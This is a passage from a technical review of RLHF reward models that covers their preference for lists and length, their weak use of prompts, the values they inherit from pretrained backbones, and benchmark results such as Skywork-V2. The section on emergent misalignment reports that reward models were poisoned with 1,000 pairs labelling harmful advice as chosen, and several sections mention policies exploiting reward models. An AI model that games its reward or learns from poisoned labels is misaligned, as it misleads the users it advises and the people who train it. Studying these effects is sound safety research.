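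The training data contains a bias towards lists. When only one response in a pair had a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that percentage corresponds to a score difference of about 0.64, which a factual error could easily outweigh. But when two responses differ only in whether they have a list, even a small difference in score decides the comparison. A reward model that had learned the labelers' tendency exactly could therefore prefer the list in every such pair, and a policy trained against it with reinforcement learning could gain the same small bonus on every response by using lists.

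Jargon is harder to explain this way, because labelers chose the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

### Judging a response without its prompt

Length, lists and jargon are all visible in the response alone. Because a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt in the training data, the loss can fall even if the model ignores prompts altogether. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measure how far this has happened by splitting the lead of response A over response B into two parts:

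r(x, A) − r(x, B) = prompt-related part(x, A, B) + prompt-free part(A, B).

They set the prompt-free part so that the remainder gives A a probability of one half when averaged over the prompts that might have produced these responses. Suppose there are two such prompts, one asking for a runny yolk and one for a hard yolk, and A and B again recommend six and twelve minutes. A good reward model might give A a lead of 1.5 for the runny yolk and −1.5 for the hard one, so the prompt-free part is 0. Another might give leads of 1.5 and 0.5, so its prompt-free part is 1.0, which leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for the prompts. This second model ranks a training pair about runny yolks correctly, but it also scores A higher when the prompt asks for a hard yolk.

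When Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in a strong reward model's training data with random others, the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where removing the question generally changed the score less than removing parts of the solution did. But a worked solution often repeats much of the question, so the model may still have had the information it needed.

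Another experiment with swapped prompts seems to show the reverse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored the response highest with its own prompt in 88% to 99% of cases, against 20% expected by chance. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the scores.

These results are compatible because replacing the egg question with a request for a poem makes both answers irrelevant, so both scores can fall sharply while the difference between them stays the same. The unchanged difference is not an error, since neither answer is a poem. Tests with random prompts therefore show that reward models can recognize an irrelevant response, but not whether they use the prompt to choose between two relevant ones.

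Mao and colleagues tested whether reward models use the prompt by building a dataset in which the correct label depended on it. They took pairs from SHP, a preference dataset based on Reddit posts, and added copies of half of them with the labels reversed. If the originally chosen response was the longer one, the copy's prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible". Otherwise, it asked for the longest possible response. A reward model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model came to prefer the responses that people had originally rejected. It scored 46.4 on RewardBench, compared with 52.0 for a model trained only on the original pairs. It had learned the simple length rule from the copies and applied it to prompts that didn't ask for a short or long answer.

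A reward model can also use the prompt in ways it shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a recent Skywork model on identical responses to prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Scores were higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. In the race test, most of this difference is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. But a response also scored about 0.09 higher when the prompt matched the race it was written for, and about 0.15 higher when the prompt matched the gender it was written for. That part does not cancel, and it rewards a policy for writing different answers for different groups.

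### Missing understanding or unused understanding

A score may follow surface features because the backbone doesn't understand the text well enough, or because preference training doesn't draw on what the backbone understands. Training the same backbone with a new method helps to distinguish these causes. If accuracy recovers, the backbone must already have had much of the necessary ability.

Mao and colleagues propose a method that postpones training on pairs in which the preferred response already scores much higher without the prompt, so that the model learns more from pairs on which its shortcuts fail. The method needs no new labels or second model. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the backbone and 300,000 pairs, it raised the RewardBench average from 72 to 82, Chat Hard from 50 to 59, and Reasoning from 78 to 89. On the dataset with the altered copies, it scored 51.6, recovering nearly all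 of the loss.

The choice of loss also affects how much a reward model's score depends on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 1.7B twice on the same data, once with the Bradley-Terry loss and once with a loss for predicting each response's rating. Both versions ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly, but replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the score by about 2.8 standard deviations in the version trained on ratings and only 2.0 in the Bradley-Terry version.

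Training on paraphrases gave more mixed results. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict human ratings and added a penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase y′ differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))², with α = 10.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that the ordinary and the repaired model ranked correctly, before and after the changes in reWordBench.

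| Section | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, changed text | Repaired, original text | Repaired, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy drop in the two chat sections, partly because accuracy on the original text was lower. On the changed text, the repaired model gained 3 to 4 points in three sections and lost 2 in Safety. It barely improved on paraphrases in Chat Hard and did slightly worse on them in Reasoning, but it handled the other kinds of change better. The penalty may therefore have worked mainly by making scores more stable in general. It was still useful in practice, because a language model acting as judge preferred responses selected by the repaired model, or written by a model trained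 with it, in up to 59% of comparisons.

Training on debiased data also fixed only part of the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was always rejected. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, with little change on RewardBench. But the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Their overall rate of choosing long or vague answers was closer to people's, but they were not much better at predicting which of those answers people would prefer.

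Some fixes change the reward model's hidden states directly. Wang and colleagues mapped one reward model's hidden states in two dimensions and found that chosen and rejected responses largely overlapped. They then added a contrastive loss to training. Each text goes through the network twice with different random units switched off, and the loss pulls the text's two vectors together and pushes those of other texts away. The overlap shrank, and GPT-4 rated the policies trained with the modified reward model slightly higher. A two-dimensional map can hide differences that exist in thousands of dimensions, so the original overlap doesn't prove that the information was missing.

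In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compress the reward model's hidden state so that it keeps little except what predicts the preference label. This should remove irrelevant detail, but it can't by itself remove length if length predicts the labels. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that when a policy had learned to exploit the reward model, its bad responses scored high but lay far from ordinary ones in the compressed space. An unusual response isn't necessarily bad, but using this distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning improved the policies.

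The evidence that reward models lack understanding comes mainly from mathematics and code. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model averaged 60.6 in mathematics but only 28.4 on the hard comparisons, and 54.5 in code but only 30.7 on the hard ones. The Nemotron model scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep style from affecting the correctness score. But its correctness scores for right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, and were clearly separated only in safety.

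The Qwen model that Li, Xu and colleagues tested shows the same divide. Its own probabilities beat trained reward models on RM-Bench's chat section, so reward heads probably leave some of a backbone's factual knowledge unused. In mathematics and code, however, the probabilities did little better than guessing, while judges that work through the problem in writing did far better. Better preference data may stop a reward head from favoring the longer of two solutions, but the head still has to find the mistake in a single pass.

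## Values that come with the backbone

Reward models learn from their preference pairs to favor long answers and lists. They can also have preferences that didn't come from labelers, because the hidden states that represent what a word means also represent how people tend to feel about it. For example, the text from which a language model learns to use the word "freedom" also contains a lot of praise for freedom. A new reward head starts with random weights, but the network underneath already associates some things with good and others with bad.

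### How meaning carries evaluation

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard, kind to cruel and beautiful to ugly. Ratings on different scales are strongly correlated, and three dimensions capture most of the variation: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in the hidden states of Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for each of 32 scales, they averaged the differences between the hidden states for ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". They then measured how far each of 360 words lay along each direction. The words' positions correlated with the ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans on every scale, with coefficients from just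 over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The dimension that explained the most variation across the scales again ran from good to bad.

When the researchers pushed a word's hidden state along one scale, the model's answers also shifted on other scales, and shifted more when the two scales' directions were close. Pushing towards "beautiful", for instance, can make the model more likely to call a piano soft. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports similar overlap in the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models look up for each token. Removing the overlap with a standard transformation lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, so the overlap seems to be part of what the words mean to people.

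If a reward head gives weight to the backbone's direction from bad to good, it raises the score of everything the backbone places towards the good end, including things that appear in no preference pair. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* similarly describes reward models as mostly reusing concepts from pretraining. But the word-rating studies examined only language models, so they don't show whether different backbones give reward models different values.

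### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a method for examining this. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the response. That takes about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

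They applied the method to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One developer had trained two of these on the same preference data, but the model built from Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built from Llama 3.2 3B gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs, while most of the Llama model's lowest scores went to fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, perhaps because such words appear often in the unsafe responses that labelers reject.

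The reward models often scored common words higher than rare ones. On the question about the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models did this even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. Word frequency is irrelevant to that question, but a model has to learn it to predict text, so the researchers suspect that the preference carried over from pretraining.

The backbone alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Most of that share disappeared once the analysis included each model's rank on RewardBench. But rank and backbone are hard to separate among these models, because three of the four Gemma models ranked in the top five and all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th.

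### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a more systematic comparison. Psychologists often divide values into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers took words for both from a validated dictionary and had the same ten reward models score them as answers to 54 questions. In various wordings, half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

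As answers to the positive questions, agency words ranked higher with the Llama models and communion words ranked higher with the Gemma models. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect what each model treats as good. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the family that favors a kind of word would rank it higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

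Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favored love and compassion over success, but by a smaller margin.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On positive questions, words for authority and fairness ranked higher with the Llama models, while words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with the Gemma models. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. Words for authority ranked higher with the Llama models whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral preference.

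### The same split before preference training

To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues computed the probabilities that the language models themselves assign to these words. They used 82 nouns that are single tokens in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Agency words again ranked higher with Llama and communion words with Gemma, and the pattern reversed for negative questions. This was true of both the chat versions and the versions with only pretraining.

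They also compared the two families with an implicit reward, treating one model as a fine-tuned version of the other. The plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever write. A junk token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁸ in Llama gets a log-ratio of 9.2, far more than any sensible answer. So the researchers weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

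score = ½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p),

where p is the token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama scores 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48, while the junk token now scores almost zero. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the method ranked all ten at the top when it compared the copy with the original.

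"Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens for the question about the greatest thing ever. "Love" came second to last, above only a Markdown symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time.

The gap generally grew with model size, but this does not necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. The score depends on probability, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will show a larger gap than a less certain model with the same top answer.

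### Same preference data, different backbones

The ten public reward models differ in more than their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on it.

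When the two reward models were trained on 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between them narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed about the same for the remaining two-thirds of training. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

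More data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, and the source of the data made little difference. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to bring the two close together. A third backbone, Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and 106,000 pairs from the other dataset did not close it.

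The public pair that ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Yang and colleagues trained the pair with their text loss, which Christian and colleagues suggest may preserve the backbone's values along with its language ability. They did not train the same pair without the text loss, so it remains unknown how much data would be needed to close the gap with an ordinary loss.

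These experiments are good evidence that the backbone affects the values in the score, but they are narrow. The answers were single words, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer sequences. The controlled runs used backbones with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and tracked two kinds of value. Christian and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so the effect of a preference for "freedom" on a chatbot's advice can only be inferred.

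Evidence from policies also suggests that values come with the backbone. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what someone should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to honesty and to kindness. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chat models on two preference datasets with two algorithms. The estimated weights changed most in the first quarter of training. After that, Qwen still gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, with every combination of dataset and algorithm.

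Such differences may also arise after pretraining. *Value Drifts (2025)* reports that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a language model's values, and that later preference training rarely changes them much. Christian and colleagues found the split between agency and communion in the pretrained models, but a chat backbone's other values may come from its developer's fine-tuning. The source makes little practical difference to someone building a reward model, since both stages are over before the reward head is added.

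### When a narrow lesson spreads

The distinctions a network has learned also affect how far it generalizes from new labels. Researchers found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested reward models for this effect.

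In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two strong Skywork reward models, built from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 1,000 pairs of responses about either medicine or personal finance. One response in each pair gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful one labeled as chosen. They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight fields.

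Before this training, neither reward model preferred the harmful response in any of the test pairs. After training on medical pairs, the Llama model preferred it in 86% of pairs outside medicine, and after training on financial pairs, in 97% of pairs outside finance. The Qwen results were 90% and 95%. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. These models preferred harmful advice in less than 10% of pairs.

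A standard benchmark would hardly reveal the change. The Llama model's RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8 to about 79, still higher than the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9. Its Safety score fell by 7 to 11 points but stayed above 85. Training on the labels had therefore not made the model reward every kind of harm. The new preference applied mostly to bad advice that sounds reasonable, and only partly to open-ended questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

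Puri and Prakash also trained the corresponding chat models on the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model favored the harmful response. A chat model favors the response to which it assigns the higher average log-probability per token.

| Backbone | Training pairs | Chat model, before | Chat model, SFT | Chat model, DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
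| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |

The reward models changed far more than the DPO models, even though they had started with no preference for harmful advice. Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. DPO trains the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, but the test used only the new ones, so the test may miss part of what the DPO models learned. The result also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward head generalizes across wordings better than a score built from token probabilities. This is normally an advantage, but here it would have spread the effect of bad labels.

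### What changed in the hidden states

A reward head's score equals the length of the hidden state h, times the length of the weight vector w, times the cosine of the angle between them. In the original Llama reward model, the hidden states for sound advice were at an average angle of 77.9° to w, and those for harmful advice were at 92.8°. With lengths of about 145 for h and 0.99 for w, the average scores were about 30 and −7. After the medical training, the angles were 90.0° for sound advice and 89.0° for harmful advice, which gives scores of about 0 and 2.6. Almost all of the change was in the hidden states, since w had turned by less than half a degree.

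Most of that movement had nothing to do with harm. The angle between the hidden states of the sound and harmful responses shrank from 27.6° to about 4°, and it shrank just as much in the politeness control. Only the harmful labels then reversed the small difference that remained. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the hidden states were already close together, but the reward model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. A small difference is presumably easier to reverse than a large one, though Puri and Prakash have not tested whether the reversal depends on the difference being small.

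So few labels could have such a wide effect only if the network already represented something that bad medical advice and bad legal advice have in common. That representation could have come from the backbone or from the reward models' earlier training on 26 million preference pairs, and the experiment does not show which. Both reward models came from the same laboratory, and nobody has yet trained a policy with the altered versions.

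Puri and Prakash reversed a model's preference for sound advice by training it on a thousand pairs, whereas training on tens of thousands of ordinary preference pairs did not close the gap between "freedom" and "love". The labels probably explain the difference. All of Puri and Prakash's pairs opposed the model's existing preference, while ordinary preference data rarely include a choice between freedom and love. Inherited values may therefore last because few labels bear on them, not because they are hard to change. Training on pairs that require a choice between agency and communion would test this.

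### Whether a scorer could be neutral

Inherited values are in one respect unavoidable, because a reward model has to score answers even when none is correct. For the question "What is the greatest thing ever?", it has to give both "freedom" and "love" a score. If the labels don't determine which ranks higher, other factors will, such as the backbone's leaning. Starting from random parameters would only replace that leaning with an arbitrary one. Understanding evaluative language also depends on associations people express when they speak, such as cruelty with disapproval and friendship with warmth. Without them, a backbone would be bad at assessing whether a condolence letter is tactful.

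But a reward model is supposed to represent the preferences of the people who labeled its data. If two reward models trained on the same labels disagree about values, at least part of the disagreement comes from the companies that built their backbones rather than from the labelers. This hardly matters for the egg question, but it could matter when a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an aging parent, because both answers can be well written and accurate. A policy in training could also exploit such a leaning, as it can with lists.

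Some associations are plainly defects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes and match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompt instructions were not enough to correct this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading reward models tended to give higher scores to sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that repeat stereotypes about gender and profession. Neither study isolates the effect of the backbone, so the preference data may be responsible for some of these results.

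Removing an unwanted association afterwards is possible in simple cases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, estimate a direction p for a bias, scaled to length 1, and subtract the hidden state's component along it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for flattery or for preferences about the writing styles of particular language models. It may also work poorly for values such as agency and communion, which Fein and colleagues did not test. If the directions for "good", "kind" and "soft" overlap, removing one also removes part of the others.

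### Choosing a backbone with values in mind

A reward model's accuracy, which developers usually use to compare backbones, is an unreliable guide to its values. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, across 24 reward models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety, morality and ethics questions with labeled answers. The scores' correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender.

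A single bias test can miss a reward model's biases. An average score near zero can hide opposite biases that cancel out, and of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A more useful check would be to train small reward models from several backbones on the same preference pairs and look for prompts on which they disagree. The existing labels don't determine which response is better on those prompts, so the developer can collect more labels for them.

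The advice to take the reward model's backbone from the policy's own family has a drawback. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to its starting values, and a reward model from the same family is likely to favor those values too. A backbone from another family might counteract them, but it risks the weak reinforcement learning results that Malik and colleagues saw with mismatched backbones. Developers who follow the advice will have to rely on preference pairs that address those values.

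## How reviews describe general reward models

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI's researchers trained each reward model for a single task, such as continuing a story cheerfully or summarizing a Reddit post. Developers now usually want one reward model that can score almost anything a chatbot writes. Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe this as a move from reward models for narrow notions of goodness, such as the usefulness of a summary, to general-purpose models that can be compared on RewardBench. As the range of prompts widens, preference pairs can cover a smaller share of it, and a reward model has to rely more on what its backbone learned before fine-tuning. Hasanaliyev and colleagues cite a review of the field in support of the usual explanation for why reward models are fine-tuned from language models.

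### What "general" covers

The obvious meaning of "general" is that a reward model handles many types of task. RewardBench 2 tests six domains. Researchers keep adding benchmarks for other kinds of response, such as *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) for long texts and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for deep research reports.

A general reward model also has to work on prompts unlike those it learned from. RewardBench 2 tests this with mostly unpublished questions, and Malik and colleagues checked that none of its prompts appeared in twenty widely used tests.

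Responses from unfamiliar policies are another challenge. RewardBench 2 includes responses from 20 models, but reinforcement learning is harder to prepare for because the policy keeps changing. Wang and colleagues addressed this with meta-learning, training the reward model on its old preference pairs in a way that also helps it distinguish the new policy's responses from one another. They report that their policies kept improving for three to four rounds of training.

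A reward model that works for every task may not suit every user. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that standard training averages the labelers' preferences into one score, which may not match what any single person wants. OpenAI found that InstructGPT's reward model generalized well to labelers whose choices it had not been trained on, but those labelers had been hired for the same job.

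### How Skywork built a general reward model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Above a RewardBench score of about 80, higher scores no longer reliably meant better results on newer benchmarks. Several teams had changed the loss function or the design of an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, but none of their versions beat the original on average. The Skywork team therefore kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and worked on the data.

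They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, they built up about a million labeled pairs over eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. They trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on labels that people had verified.
2. For each verified pair, they searched the unverified pool for similar ones, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly.
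3. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar verified pairs in their prompt as examples.

The number of similar pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability the reward model gives the verified choice. It is 8 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up. If the reward model gives the better egg answer a probability of 0.82, the search returns two similar pairs. If it gives the wrong answer the higher probability, the search returns eight.

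The people who verified labels had to follow a written protocol. They used a search engine to check facts and had a language model run any code. They could consult language models for other questions, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

The second stage was fully automated. The best reward model from the first stage, together with one trained only on verified labels, helped decide which of the remaining public pairs to keep and which to send to language models for new labels. The final training set had 26 million pairs, of which only about a million came from the first stage. For the other roughly 25 million, language models applied the standard people had set, and no person checked the labels.

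The team trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares some of them with two older models. The last column is the average over seven benchmarks, none of which specifically tests languages.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
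| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |

On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favor correctness over style, even the smallest new model beat the 2024 Skywork model by almost 10 points, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. This result supports the view that older reward models often failed to use what their backbones could represent.

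The results also narrow the lead of judges that write out their reasoning. The best such judge in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, slightly above the 82.6 of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a reward head. On PPE's questions with checkable answers, the Skywork model scored 75.1, compared with 73.7 for a 70-billion-parameter judge that took a majority vote over 32 written judgments. A single pass over the text can apparently detect more errors than results from earlier reward heads suggested.

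### Which models lead RewardBench 2

The largest Llama model in the new Skywork series had the highest average score in Malik and colleagues' published results for RewardBench 2. The table shows five of the ten best models. LMUnit is a language model trained as a judge, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat models prompted to judge.

| Domain | Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Claude Opus 4 |
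|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 83.7 |

Both chat models date from 2025, so this ranking is not current. Newer chat models would probably do better, especially in mathematics, where Gemini was already 12 points ahead of the best Skywork model.

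In the table, the 2024 Skywork model with the Llama 3.1 8B backbone scored 71.8 on this benchmark, and its successor scored 84.1. Most of this 12-point gain presumably comes from the preference data, which grew from tens of thousands of pairs to 26 million. But 26 million labels contain at most about 3 megabytes of information, so most of the knowledge behind the scores must come from pretraining.

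Even that many labels did not remove the differences between backbones. With the same preference data and almost the same number of parameters, the Llama model scored nearly 6 points higher than the Qwen3 model. The two scored the same in mathematics, but the Llama model scored 16 points higher at checking precise instructions, a difference of 26 of the 160 prompts.

### The citation behind the usual explanation

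Hasanaliyev and colleagues refer readers to Wang and colleagues "for a review" when they claim that language models "bake in the requisite semantic understanding". The Wang paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, is a research report on mistaken or ambiguous preference labels and on reward models that generalize poorly to new data. It reviews earlier work only briefly, as background to its own experiments.

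In that background, Wang and colleagues write that developers often start a reward model from the SFT model and add a linear layer that produces the score. They don't explain why or compare this with other starting points. They mention training a reward model "from scratch" on each group of preference pairs, but this seems to mean starting afresh for each group, not from random parameters.

The reference therefore supports the statement that developers usually build reward models from language models, but not the explanation of why they do. Experiments with frozen backbones and with transfer between languages support that explanation better than a review could, but the cited work contains none of this evidence.

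### Reasons in the surveys and textbooks

Chaudhari and colleagues come closest to an argument. They describe a prompt and the text written so far as a state, and write that pretraining on large amounts of text is "necessary to learn an initially good representation" of such states. They make this point about the policy and cite no experiment for it, but it also applies to a reward model, which scores the same states.

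Their analysis of preference data suggests a reason why the representation matters so much. They define two ratios:

κ = prompts with feedback / all possible prompts

ρ = responses with feedback / all possible responses to those prompts.

Human rankings cover almost none of the responses a reward model might have to score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and OpenAI's labelers ranked at most nine per prompt. Countless scoring functions fit such data perfectly, but almost all of them give wrong scores to new responses. Something other than the labels has to favor the functions that generalize well, and a pretrained backbone is an obvious candidate. Chaudhari and colleagues list the pretrained model's characteristics among the things that affect generalization, but they give no evidence for this.

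The ratios exaggerate the problem, because nearly all of those 10⁴⁵⁰ responses are gibberish that no policy would generate. A more useful measure would count only responses that a policy might plausibly generate, though the labels would still cover very few of them.

Chaudhari and colleagues also call a reward model's size and starting point "critical determinants of its performance", this time citing experiments. But the evidence on the starting point is weaker than this wording suggests. They report that OpenAI found only a slight advantage in the starting point it chose for InstructGPT. They also write that Askell and colleagues' extra training on public votes helped smaller models most. Askell and colleagues found the opposite with 500 preference pairs, where only models with more than about a billion parameters clearly benefited.

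In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (revised October 2026), Xiao and Zhu introduce the pretrained language model as "one simple approach" among many ways to build a reward model. They give the practical reason that the reward model is itself a language model, so developers can train it with the usual procedure and only have to replace the loss. In an earlier chapter, they explain that pretraining makes it unnecessary to train a complex network from scratch when labels are scarce. This is the standard argument for pretraining, and they don't apply it specifically to reward models.

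They overstate the effect of training on pairs when they write that it "ensures that the reward model is sensitive to subtle differences" between responses. The reward model in the RM-Bench example was trained on pairs, yet it scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat only 0.01 higher than a wrong one.

Liu, Shi and Sun, who write for statisticians, treat the backbone as a feature map, a function φ that turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers. The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. With the score written as η · φ(x, y), the Bradley-Terry model becomes

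P(A preferred to B) = σ(η · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]).

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between two lists of features. For example, if the features of the two egg answers are (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0.25), their difference is (0, 0, 0.75). The first two weights in η then don't affect how well the formula fits this pair, so the label provides information only about the third.

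The description explains what a backbone contributes, but not why the features should come from a language model. Liu, Shi and Sun write that pretraining provides linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities, but they don't compare it with any alternative. The regression also describes only a frozen backbone, while they note that developers usually train the whole network, which also changes the features. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters, because their reward model with a frozen backbone improved little when they raised the number of training pairs from 40,000 to 400,000.

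### One response under a survey's scheme

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* as the first comprehensive survey of reward models for large language models. They give no reason for using a language model as the base of a reward model. Their main contribution is a classification that covers each stage from collecting preferences to using the reward model.

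Suppose a developer uses a Skywork V2 model to choose between the two egg answers, and it scores the six-minute answer higher. Under the scheme, that score has these properties:

| Part of the scheme | Options | The egg score |
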